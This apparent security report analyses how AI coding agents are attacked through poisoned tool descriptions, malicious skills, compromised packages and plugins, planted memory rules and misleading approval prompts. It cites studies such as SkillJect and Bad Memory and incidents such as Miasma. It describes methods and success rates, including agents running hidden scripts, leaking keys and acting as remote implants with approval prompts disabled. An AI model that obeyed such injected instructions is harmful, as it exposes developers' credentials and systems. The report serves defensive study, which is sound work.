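In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. Suppose the developer of the web shop connects one server that converts currencies and another that creates pull requests on GitHub. An attacker could use the currency tool's description to instruct the model to include the shop's private settings in every pull request. The model might do so without calling the currency tool, and the GitHub server would publish the settings with its own valid credentials. Tools can interfere with each other like this because the harness puts all their descriptions in one context, and nothing limits a description's influence to its own tool. Tools can also interfere by accident, as when two vague descriptions lead the model to pick the wrong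 tool.

A description can also change after the developer approves it, because the server sends its list again in later sessions. The harness can catch this fairly easily by computing a hash of the approved description (a short fingerprint of the exact text) and asking the developer to approve the description again if the hash changes. This works on prose as well as on code, because a hash doesn't depend on what the text means. But it can't help if the description was hostile from the start, or if a server with an accurate description later returns hostile results.

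Many tool servers run on the developer's own machine, and some project files can start one. An attacker who writes such a server doesn't need to trick the model, because the server's code can usually read the developer's files directly. Tool poisoning helps an attacker most when the server runs on another machine or in a sandbox and the agent has access that the server lacks.

The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a criminal campaign that the security company Socket found in at least 19 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Some of the packages had misspellings of "Claude Code" as names. After at least 48 hours, the malware added a fake tool server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with a prompt injection that told the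 model to gather login keys and cloud credentials in a local folder.

By then the malware had already stolen credentials with ordinary code, so the injection only gave it a second route. The injection may have helped disguise the activity, since a coding agent reading a settings file attracts less suspicion than an unknown program doing the same. Blocking the packages would have stopped both routes.

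### Why skills mix prose with code

A skill often contains both written instructions and scripts, because a task such as preparing a release involves judgement, which is easiest to explain in prose, and mechanical work, which a script does more reliably. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the skill format, which Anthropic published as an open standard. The harness first loads only each skill's name and description, and the agent reads the main file, SKILL.md, when it needs the skill.

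A reviewer therefore has to check what a skill's scripts do and what its prose might lead a model to do with any of its other tools. Red Hat Developer (2026) warns that text in an otherwise legitimate skill can direct a model to read sensitive files, and calls this the one surface with "no automated defense". Scanners for skills do exist, so that is too pessimistic, but Jia and colleagues found that they miss a lot.

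The method treats a skill as the text of SKILL.md plus its accompanying files. The attack adds a harmful script to the files and rewrites the text to present that script as a required preparation step. The rewritten text doesn't have to mention anything harmful.

An attacking model writes the first version of the text, d′, and a victim agent then attempts a normal task with the poisoned skill. An evaluator checks the agent's action log to see whether it ran the script, ignored it or refused. If the attack failed, the attacking model uses this diagnosis to rewrite the text and leaves the script unchanged. The attacking model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was years old by then, so the attack didn't need an advanced model.

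Jia and colleagues took 100 skills from ClawHub, a public site for sharing them, and wrote a task for each. Their scripts had four aims: leaking data, raising privileges, writing to files outside the workspace and installing a backdoor. The table gives results for Claude Code running different models. Because of the cost, the researchers tested the newer models on a random sample of 30 skills.

| Model | Skills | Harmful script ran |
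|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 100 | 97.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 100 | 94.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 83.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 30 | 95.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30 | 92.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30 | 90.2% |
| MiMo-V2.7 | 30 | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 28.7% |

All ten models ran in the same product, so the differences come from the models. Changing the product made little difference. The first four models averaged 80.5% on the agent platform OpenClaw and 80.7% in Claude Code.

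These rates reflect the best of several attempts, since the attacking model could revise its text over about five rounds. An attack counted as successful as soon as the script started, even if a sandbox would have prevented any damage, and the test assumed the agent had already selected the poisoned skill. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 differs slightly between the main results (47.0%) and the experiment on repeated revision (52.8%).

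An attacker who publishes a poisoned skill can refine it only on agents they can run, but victims may use other models. Poisoned skills that Jia and colleagues refined on GLM-4.7 worked 79.8% of the time on MiniMax-M2.1, 49.8% on GPT-5-mini and 35.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also worked between 70% and 80% of the time on new tasks for the same skill. A poisoned skill can therefore work on models and tasks the attacker didn't test, though less reliably.

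When the researchers instead wrote malicious commands openly in SKILL.md, with no extra script, no model carried them out. This comparison favours SkillJect, which could revise its text over several attempts. But even with a single attempt and no feedback, SkillJect succeeded 80.5% of the time on GLM-4.7, so hiding the malicious commands in a script and giving the agent a plausible reason to run it must explain most of the gap. Agents also refused or ignored most of the malicious instructions in skills the researchers collected from public sources.

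These results support the view that skills are an ordinary supply-chain problem more strongly than Jia and colleagues suggest. The harmful part of a successful SkillJect attack is a conventional malicious script, and the prose works like a misleading installation guide. In one respect a skill is less useful to an attacker than a library, because a library's installation script can run automatically, without anyone being persuaded to run it. The agent changes the attack by reading the guide and running the script itself, possibly while the developer is doing something else.

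*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* tested 2,826 hostile skill files and found similarly high success rates, as Vaughan (2026) reports in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*. Attacks succeeded 95.5% to 96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code.

### What scanners and warnings catch

Jia and colleagues ran four scanners on the skills they had poisoned. The scanners flagged 61.5% on average, ranging from 53.1% for Skill Vetter to 65.0% for ClawGuard Auditor. A scanner that inspects each file separately can miss the connection between innocent instructions and a harmful script. But the scanners could read the script itself, so part of this failure is poor performance at ordinary malware detection. The detection rates also mean little on their own, because the test included no harmless skills to show how often the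 scanners raise false alarms.

A run-time warning stopped some attacks better than others. The researchers told the agent to read every script before running it and to refuse anything harmful. On GLM-4.7, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 48.3%. The rate fell from 98% to 10% for scripts that leaked data, but only from 98% to 77% for scripts that wrote to unauthorised files. The agent probably let more of the file-writing scripts through because many legitimate setup scripts also write files, whereas few have an innocent reason to send passwords to a stranger.

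Audits of public registries suggest how often attackers use skills, but the estimate depends on what counts as malicious. In February 2026, Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh for its *ToxicSkills* audit. It found a critical security issue in 13.4% of them, a category that included passwords skill developers had exposed by mistake. Human reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 skills, or 1.9%.

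The security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub at about the same time and judged 341 (11.9%) to be malicious. It attributed 335 of those to a single campaign, *ClawHavoc*, whose skills listed a false prerequisite, a program that stole passwords. One attacker can therefore account for nearly the whole rate, and a registry could remove hundreds of such skills after recognising one. Neither audit measured how many people installed the skills or how often an agent followed them. The false prerequisite is an old trick that works on people, and SkillJect's rewriting process produced a nearly identical one.

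### Plugin4Shell

Reviewing a plugin is of little use if its author can replace it afterward. Marketplaces therefore often "pin" a plugin to a particular commit, a saved version of its repository that Git identifies by a hash. The developer's agent should then install only that commit.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit but never checked which commit they received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could give other code a label that Git confused with the pinned version. The agent would then install that code while its records still showed the approved commit. Comparing the downloaded commit with the pinned one would have exposed the substitution.

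ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* points out that the model plays no part in this attack. The harness lacked the check, and any program that installs extensions from Git could have the same flaw. The hash comparison protects a skill's prose as fully as its code, because the hash covers both.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), an installed plugin is at risk when the marketplace moves its pin to a newer commit. The attacker must also control the repository, which for three of the four products has to be on a host that allows the misleading labels, such as Bitbucket or a private Git server, but not GitHub. Gemini CLI had a different version of the flaw, which limiting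 plugins to GitHub wouldn't stop.

An attacker could plausibly get control of a repository. AIR says that in earlier research, a malicious skill it built reached more than 26,000 agents, and takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use affected 134,000. These are the company's own counts, and it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers. The agents counted are not known victims of Plugin4Shell.

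Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Google, which was retiring Gemini CLI, decided not to issue one. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that Anthropic's release notes didn't mention the fix, and it found no CVE identifier and no advisory from any of the four vendors. Counting advisories can therefore understate conventional flaws as well as prompt injection.

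### The tampered Claude Code extension

An editor extension is a conventional program that adds features to a code editor. Anthropic offers one that connects Claude Code to editors such as Cursor and VS Code. On 29 October 2026, an attacker with access to Cursor's extension marketplace replaced this extension with a modified copy. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that the copy was available for about 11 hours.

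The attacker's code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). It tried to open a lasting remote connection to the machine and sent back details about the user, along with the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like passwords or cloud keys. The developer didn't have to ask Claude for anything, and no model read any hostile text.

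Checking the publisher would not have caught the malicious copy of the Claude Code extension for Cursor. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) reports that it appeared under Anthropic's verified account. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that Anthropic told Microsoft no one had breached its own systems. The editor should therefore have been able to detect the change by checking a signature made with a key that only Anthropic held. A company that waited a day before installing new releases would also have avoided the copy, which was available for 11 hours.

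Ordinary limits on permissions reduced the damage. Cursor says turning on remote access required administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines. The malicious code also contained mistakes, including a faulty check that often stopped it from enabling remote access on Macs. Uninstalling the extension doesn't remove what it left behind, so affected developers had to inspect their machines.

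A similar attack had already succeeded without an agent's help. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a developer who lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025 after installing a fake extension for the Solidity programming language. In both cases the victim used an AI code editor, but the attack would have worked much the same in an editor without AI. Claude Code contributed to the October attack mainly by being popular enough to attract victims.

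### Miasma

The Miasma malware stole credentials from package builders and changed agents' settings. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reports that it reached 32 of Red Hat's npm packages on 1 June 2026 and 57 other packages two days later. The attackers had hijacked a build pipeline, so the Red Hat packages came with valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements identifying the build process that produced a package. The attestations were accurate, but they couldn't show that an attacker had supplied the code.

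Its predecessor had done something similar in May. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) describes malware that stole credentials and attached itself to Claude Code and VS Code, so it ran again whenever the developer opened either one.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes how the Miasma worm used the same idea on a larger scale. The worm connected one malicious program to seven configuration files that run commands automatically, belonging to Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. Opening an infected project or installing its dependencies could start the malware. Ordinary software runs these commands, so unlike instructions that persist in an agent's memory between sessions, they don't depend on whether a model follows them.

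In July, attackers put malware containing the name Miasma into four packages of AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages. OX Security, quoted in The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026), says that it was different malware and doesn't attribute it to the earlier group. The article lists "AI tool poisoning" among the malware's functions. But @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) describes a function that rewrote settings for Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and VS Code, which again reran the malicious code when someone opened a project. This works without a malicious tool description or a model that follows one.

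The July attack also showed that some conventional controls were no longer enough. Many companies turn off installation scripts, but this code ran when a program loaded the package. The provenance attestations were again valid. GMO Flatt Security, in an analysis reported by @IT, recommends a waiting period for new releases, along with other layers of protection. A waiting period works only if someone else notices the problem first, and it also delays urgent fixes.

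This malware had more places to hide and more credentials to steal because of agents. But a reviewer can recognise a command in a settings file without predicting how a model will respond to it.

### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can register one and wait for an agent to install it. The older equivalent is typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular packages.

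The main measurement of how often models invent package names is now out of date. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names appeared in all ten repetitions. This repetition matters more than the overall rate because an attacker can only exploit names that recur.

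Those models wrote code without consulting a registry. An agent that searches the registry can find that a name is missing and choose another package, and an attempt to install a missing package fails. The old percentages therefore don't measure the risk for a current agent. But searching no longer protects the agent once an attacker has registered the name, because the search then returns a real package, perhaps with a convincing description. The agent would have to check who published it, how old it is and whether anyone uses it.

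Tencent (2026) describes the package names that models invent as predictable and specific to each model, which would let an attacker register a name in advance and allow it to age. It also acknowledges that targeted poisoning of package names isn't entirely new. Tencent adds that models tend to choose outdated versions of real packages, which is a more ordinary problem. Attackers can search AI-generated projects for those versions and exploit their publicly known flaws. A conventional dependency scanner can find these outdated versions.

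Conventional software can also recommend missing components. Cursor, Windsurf and other editors inherited a list of suggested extensions from Microsoft, but some of those extensions didn't exist in the editors' own registry. According to The Hacker News' *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions, Creating Supply Chain Risk* (2026), researchers at Koi registered several of the unclaimed names and uploaded harmless placeholders, one of which was installed at least 500 times. No model had invented the names, and developers trusted the suggestion because it came from their editor.

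The editors' makers had a fixed list and corrected it, but nobody can list in advance every package name a model might invent. A company doesn't need such a list if its agents can install packages only from a registry of approved software, because an invented name won't be there unless somebody has approved it.

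## Whether memory and instruction files make an attack last

An injected instruction normally disappears at the end of a session, because the harness starts the next one with a fresh context. It can last longer if it reaches something the agent will load again. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) note in *Bad Memory* that some of the malicious skills Snyk found on ClawHub altered files that agents read again in later sessions. Uninstalling such a skill doesn't undo what the agent wrote to those files while using it.

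### Three kinds of memory

"Memory" in a coding agent can mean three things. The first is instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which sit in the project and may refer to other files of preferences or notes. The second is the notes that many products save outside the project, often in a hidden folder. The third is a searchable store, which holds a larger collection of records from which the agent retrieves those that seem relevant to the current request.

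| Kind of memory | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | What the user sees | How to remove an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The developer, the agent, and anyone whose changes the project accepts | At the start of each session, though it may never open the files they refer to | Ordinary text, usually with a version history | Edit the file and look for copies elsewhere |
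| Notes the product saves | The agent, the product, and any program running with the user's permissions | Often at the start of each session | Little, unless the user looks for them | Delete the note, since restoring the project won't affect it |
| Searchable store | The agent, whoever runs the store, and sometimes other users | When a search returns the record | Often only the agent's answer | Find the record and any others the system derived from it |

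Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its saved memory into the system prompt when a session starts, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found Hermes much easier to poison than OpenClaw. It concludes that agents become "proportionally easier to poison" as they use memory more freely, but a comparison of two products that differ in other ways can't establish a proportion. Some agents avoid the problem by keeping no long-term memory. HackSynth, a penetration-testing agent, summarises its own command history instead, according to T Y and Nath.

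### From a bug report to a later session

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describes the process with two operations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here τ_t is the record of everything that happened in session t, including the text that tools returned. After the session, the update U combines this record with the old memory M_{t−1} to produce the new memory M_t. Before a session, the retrieval step ρ uses the developer's request x_t to select c_t, which is what the agent receives from memory. The attacker only has to change one tool result in one session.

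Suppose a customer of the web shop adds a sentence to a bug report, worded as a standing preference, saying that proposed changes should always include the shop's settings file. The agent fixes the bug without incident, but the sentence is now part of τ_1, and the update condenses it into a short note about how the developer likes changes prepared. The customer then deletes the sentence from the report. Three weeks later, the developer asks for a new payment page. The retrieval step selects the note as relevant, and the agent publishes the settings file, including the passwords in it.

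By then there is nothing suspicious for the developer to find in the bug report, and the note is the only outside text in the new session. Unless the memory system recorded where the note came from, the agent can't tell it from a preference the developer stated. The memory update may also have merged it with genuine notes, in which case deleting one entry leaves part of the instruction behind.

### AgentPoison and MINJA

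The first attacks on agent memory assumed an attacker with more access than the customer has. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. Each agent retrieved past examples by turning texts into vectors (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together) and choosing the examples nearest to the request. The researchers added a few malicious examples and searched for a trigger phrase that would move any request containing it into a part of the vector space that ordinary requests didn't occupy, where the malicious examples were the nearest.

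Triggered requests retrieved a malicious example 82% of the time and led to the harmful result 63% of the time, with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. Requests without the trigger worked almost normally. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the 82% retrieval rate, not the 63% rate of harmful results.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to part of the store and examine the model that produced the vectors, although their triggers worked with other such models too. The trigger also had to appear in the victim's request, and a stranger has no obvious way to put a chosen phrase into what a developer types.

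*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that works without direct write access to the memory store. An ordinary user questioned an agent that saved its own reasoning, and the resulting misleading records then affected other users of the same memory. Chu reports a 98.2% injection success rate, which measures how often records got into memory, not how often they caused harm. The attack suits services where many users share a memory. An outsider usually can't question the agent on a developer's laptop, so neither result shows that a bug report could poison that agent's memory.

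### Tests on coding products

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested an attacker who could only publish a document. The researchers used two real products, Claude Code and OpenClaw, but ran both on DeepSeek and Qwen models and gave them office tasks in a simulated workspace. The user gave the agent a document and asked a question about it. The document contained an instruction to remember a rule, such as inviting an extra person to every calendar event. In a new session, the user asked the agent to create an event, and the researchers checked whether it invited the attacker.

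| Product | Rule saved to memory | Rule caused a leak in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 66.9% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 73.7% | 55.5% |

The later-session figures apparently come from trials that began with the rule already in memory, since Claude Code's later-session rate is higher than the rate at which it saved the rule. If so, multiplying the two columns gives a rough success rate for the whole attack of about 55% on Claude Code and 41% on OpenClaw.

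Checking for harm only in the session when the document arrives would miss much of it. In 6.4% of trials, Claude Code running Qwen3-Max leaked data in that first session, but in 70.0%, a stored rule caused a leak later.

Claude Code saved the rule more often from plain text (91.4% of the time) than from a PDF (61.9%) or an image (47.5%). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because plain text enters the context directly, whereas the agent has to open a PDF or image with a tool and is more likely to treat the result as untrusted. Coding agents usually fetch bug reports with a tool too, so the PDF and image figures are probably the better guide to attacks through bug reports.

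In a separate comparison, Claude Code saved the rule 83.0% of the time when the text sounded like the user's own request and 48.1% of the time when it was impersonal. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models use style to judge who is speaking, although OpenClaw showed hardly any difference.

More reassuringly, Gadgil and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex with models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that outside text rarely got an agent to overwrite its own instruction files. But this was an initial exploration with no reported success rate, and these files were a different kind of memory from the one Huang and colleagues poisoned. The difference in results could come from the models, the type of memory or the effort put into the attack. Nobody appears to have repeated Huang and colleagues' test on Anthropic's own models.

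The main experiment in *Bad Memory* assumed the attacker had already changed a file. The researchers planted a rule, then gave the agent a routine task, an unrelated task, and another task like the first. One rule told the agent to make new Python files print the user's private login key. Another told it to install a library version with known vulnerabilities. Each percentage covers ten trials.

| Model | Obeyed the key rule, first and last session | Key rule still in the files | Obeyed the library rule, first and last session | Library rule still in the files |
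|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60%, then 100% | 100% | 80%, then 10% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, then 0% | 100% | 70%, then 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, then 0% | 0% | 0%, then 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, then 0% | 20% | 80%, then 10% | 100% |

By the last session, the vulnerable version of the library was already on the machine, so Haiku and GPT-5.5 had no reason to install it again. The fall to 10% for the library rule therefore isn't a sign of resistance. A result of zero in ten trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

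Opus 4.7 never followed the key rule but left it in place every time. When a third rule told it to recommend a particular credit card, it usually warned the user and asked whether to delete the lines. Asking is reasonable, because an agent that deletes instructions without asking could remove legitimate ones. But the rule remains for the next session, which the developer may run on a cheaper model that follows it.

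Poisoned guidance doesn't always have a measurable effect. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenCode malicious instruction files meant to make them write vulnerable code that still passes its tests. Across 36 tasks, the share of secure solutions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. If each task ran once, the largest change is about three tasks. An attacker who names one library version therefore seems more likely to succeed than one who tries to weaken code in general, though the two experiments used different models and tasks.

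Developers may not learn that a file influenced an agent's work. Claude Code named the instruction file in about two-thirds of its final messages, whereas OpenCode mentioned it almost exclusively in its reasoning, which developers may not read. Agents that identified the file as an attack still sometimes produced vulnerable code.

Attackers who can already run code can change an agent's saved memory directly, without persuading the agent to save anything. Cisco showed this with a malicious npm package that changed Claude Code's saved memory and a setting that runs whenever the user submits a request. According to Gadgil and colleagues, the change affected every project and survived restarts until Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50.

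### Instructions that copy themselves

An agent can also spread an instruction by writing it into new files. HiddenLayer demonstrated this on coding assistants in 2025 with an attack called CopyPasta. The attack hid an instruction in a project's licence or readme file, disguised as a licence notice that belonged in the project's other files. Cursor copied the text into files it edited, and any agent that later read one of those files could receive the same instruction.

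Gadgil and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 never installed the vulnerable library, but it copied the instruction from a file of project preferences into AGENTS.md without any attacker requesting it. Codex loads AGENTS.md in every session, so a rule that the agent might have overlooked became part of its standing guidance.

The code an agent writes can also carry an attack forward. Haiku's rate rose from 60% to 100%, which Gadgil and colleagues attribute to the file it produced in the first session. That file contained the code that read the login key, so in the last session the same code looked like normal practice for the project. Deleting the original rule from CLAUDE.md would not have removed this code.

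The malicious text spreads to another project only if someone brings an affected file into it and an agent there reads the text and follows it. Ordinary computer worms can run on each new machine without relying on a model to follow instructions. The copies also appear as changes to files, so a developer who reviews them may spot a licence notice that nobody asked for.

### The November 2026 implant reports

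On 12 November 2026, the security company Darktrace published *Living off the AI*, which demonstrates Claude Code working as a remotely controlled implant. An implant is software that an intruder leaves on a machine to carry out orders. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) reports that the demonstration was a laboratory test and that Darktrace had not seen the technique in a real attack.

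The attacker in this test already controlled the developer's machine and had taken the user's Claude credentials from it. The attacker's program installed a system service that repeatedly started Claude Code with its approval prompts turned off. Each new process read a job from a shared memory store on Anthropic's platform, carried it out and wrote the result back. Over nine jobs, the agent explored a simulated company network, found a working account and uploaded a 1 GB file to Anthropic's servers.

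The agent persisted on the machine through the system service, a conventional technique. The memory store carried messages between the intruder and the agent, and nothing in it had to look like the developer's own guidance. The test is therefore weak evidence about memory poisoning. Darktrace said the platform had no vulnerability to report.

The intruder's traffic was concealed because it all went to the address that Claude Code normally contacts. The intruder could also state a goal in English and leave the model to work out the commands. A standard API key gave access to the memory stores, but credentials issued through OAuth, a system for granting limited access, did not, so companies can make this harder by taking ordinary care of their keys. Darktrace also recommends watching for unusual agent behaviour, a kind of monitoring it sells.

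### Old persistence in a new form

Gadgil and colleagues compare poisoned memory to stored cross-site scripting, in which the website keeps the attacker's script. They compare ordinary prompt injection to the "reflected" version, in which the script affects only the request that carries it. The comparison holds for how long each attack lasts, but not for how to prevent it. A website can encode saved text so that browsers display it without running it, but a remembered preference is useless unless the agent acts on it.

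Startup scripts and scheduled tasks sustain an attack more dependably than written instructions, because a stored rule works only if the agent retrieves and follows it. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes malware that added a scheduled task to check every 15 minutes that it was still running and restart it if necessary. Huang and colleagues tested whether stored rules lost their effect after harmless sessions and found no steady decline. After five such sessions, however, the attack success rate had fallen in all eight combinations of product and task, from 36.7% to 10.0% in one and from 96.7% to 93.3% in another.

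Conventional persistence is also easier to look for. The tampered Claude Code extension left startup scripts that remained after the user removed it, but Focused Hunts' *Tampered Claude Code Extension in the Cursor Marketplace Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) lists the folders defenders can check and the Windows log entry that records a new scheduled task. An investigator can list everything that starts automatically, including commands like those Miasma added to agents' settings, and check what each one does.

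The library rule in *Bad Memory* shows why prose is harder to check. It looked like a routine note about test data and gave a plausible reason for needing an exact version of the library. Opus 4.7 installed the library in nine of ten single-session trials and recognised that version's known vulnerabilities in the tenth. A human reviewer would have had to look up the version number to find them. A hash could show that the file had changed but not whether the change was legitimate, because developers want agents to update their notes.

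Warning the model helps more before the attacker's rule is stored than afterwards. Huang and colleagues told the agents not to save rules from outside sources, and to ask before following a stored rule that might disclose information. With this warning, Claude Code saved the rule from a PDF in 6.7% of trials in the calendar task, down from 83.3%. When the rule was already in memory, the warning made no difference, and Claude Code still invited the attacker in 96.7% of trials.

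## Whether human approval protects the user

An agent that asks before it acts gives the user a chance to stop an attack the model missed. Coding agents ask for two kinds of consent, and vendors and researchers disagree about what users accept when they consent.

The first is trust in a folder, which the developer gives by accepting a prompt when starting the agent in a new project. It lets the agent load the project's settings and instruction files, and in some products it also lets programs named in those settings start. This trust covers files the developer may never have opened. The second is consent to a single action, given at an approval prompt. It covers only what the prompt describes, so it offers little protection if the description is wrong. The developer of the web shop would trust the folder once, then approve the test run and the edit to the discount function separately.

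Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI carry a developer's trust in a folder over to every later session. Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a February 2026 disclosure about this behaviour. All three vendors closed the report without a fix, and Antunovic accepts that the behaviour is by design. But if a colleague merges a stranger's contribution next week, the approval the developer gave today will cover files that didn't exist yet.

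### Programs that start when a project opens

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that Check Point reported to Anthropic in 2025. All three involved configuration files that Claude Code reads from the project.

The first flaw concerned hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points, such as the start of a session. According to the trust prompt, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so the researchers expected to be asked again before anything ran, but their hook ran as soon as they accepted the prompt. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 with a clearer warning and published a security advisory.

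An attacker could exploit the second flaw without the user's consent. Two settings let a project approve its own tool servers in advance, and Claude Code started them before the user could read the trust prompt. The researchers' harmless test program, a calculator, opened on top of the prompt while it was still unanswered. In September, Anthropic changed Claude Code to start tool servers only after the user answers the prompt.

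In the third, a project setting changed the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the user's API key, before the user answered the trust prompt, so an attacker could collect the key even if the user then answered no. The key also gave access to files that the user's whole team had stored with Anthropic. People can't normally download files they have uploaded there, but the researchers used the key to ask Claude for a copy, which they could download. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Anthropic's fix in December held back all requests until the user had answered.

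In each case, the harness ran a command, started a program or sent a key because a settings file specified it, so none of these flaws depended on the model's judgement. The fixes for the second and third flaws made the harness wait for the user's answer before acting.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, tested what happens after a developer accepts the trust prompt in the command-line versions of four agents. In all four, a hostile project could specify a tool server and approve it, and the agent started the server as soon as the developer accepted the prompt. The server ran before the model had done anything, outside any sandbox and with the developer's full privileges. All four prompts selected "yes" by default, so the developer could accept by pressing Enter.

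| Agent | Trust prompt mentions tool servers | Trust prompt lists each server |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Claude Code's prompt used to be more informative. Before version 2.1, it warned that the project's tool-server file could execute code and offered to open the project with tool servers disabled. The newer prompt asks whether the developer created or trusts the project, and adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". A tool server, however, can read any file on the machine that the developer can.

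Adversa AI also found that Claude Code shows the developer a second warning, in red with "No, exit" selected, if a project tries to turn off approval prompts, but not if a project approves its own tool servers. By Adversa AI's account, either setting can give an attacker the developer's full privileges, so its claim that the tool-server setting is strictly more dangerous is an overstatement. However, a tool server runs every time, whereas an agent without approval prompts does harm only if the model initiates a harmful action.

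Anthropic declined the report. It said the trust prompt is the boundary for everything a project configures, so when a program starts after the user says yes, the boundary is working as designed. It described the stricter treatment of the other setting as an extra layer of defence on a different surface. Adversa AI doesn't dispute where Anthropic put the boundary, but argues that a developer who reads "trust this folder" will think of the code inside the folder and won't expect an unseen program to reach their login keys. Adversa AI tested the other three agents only after Anthropic replied, and decided it couldn't report a convention shared by four products as a bug to each vendor.

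The freedom that build scripts already have lends some support to Anthropic's position, as it did with the embedded browsers. But a developer chooses to run those scripts, and nothing in the current prompt indicates that opening the project will start a program. Anthropic's position also conflicts with its response in 2025, when it treated an uninformative trust prompt as a vulnerability. The hooks that Check Point reported ran after the user had said yes, and Anthropic still published an advisory and rewrote the prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that the rewritten prompt mentioned commands in the tool-server file, so version 2.1 apparently removed this warning or a later form of it.

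Companies can use centrally managed settings, which nothing in a project can override, to stop Claude Code projects from approving their own tool servers. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa AI's Alex Polyakov says he has rarely seen companies do this.

### When the prompt names the wrong file

An approval prompt for an edit normally names the file to be changed. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, found six coding assistants that could name one file in the prompt and change another. The cause was a symbolic link, a file name that leads to another file elsewhere on the disk. Wiz built a repository in which an apparent settings file was a link to the file that controls who may log in to the developer's machine. The readme contained an instruction to add a line to the settings, and an agent that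 followed it gave the attacker a way to log in.

| Product | When the developer could object | Position on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | After the change, with an Undo button | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | After the change, though the buttons were labelled Accept and Reject | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Augment | Never | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Cursor | Before the change, but the prompt named the link | Fixed in version 3.0 |
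| Google Antigravity | Before the change, but the prompt named the link | Fixed |
| Claude Code | Before the change, but the prompt named the link | Report rejected; later versions warn |

In half of these products, the harm occurred before anyone approved anything. A more careful developer could have undone the edit in Amazon Q or Windsurf, but the attacker's key would have been in place until then.

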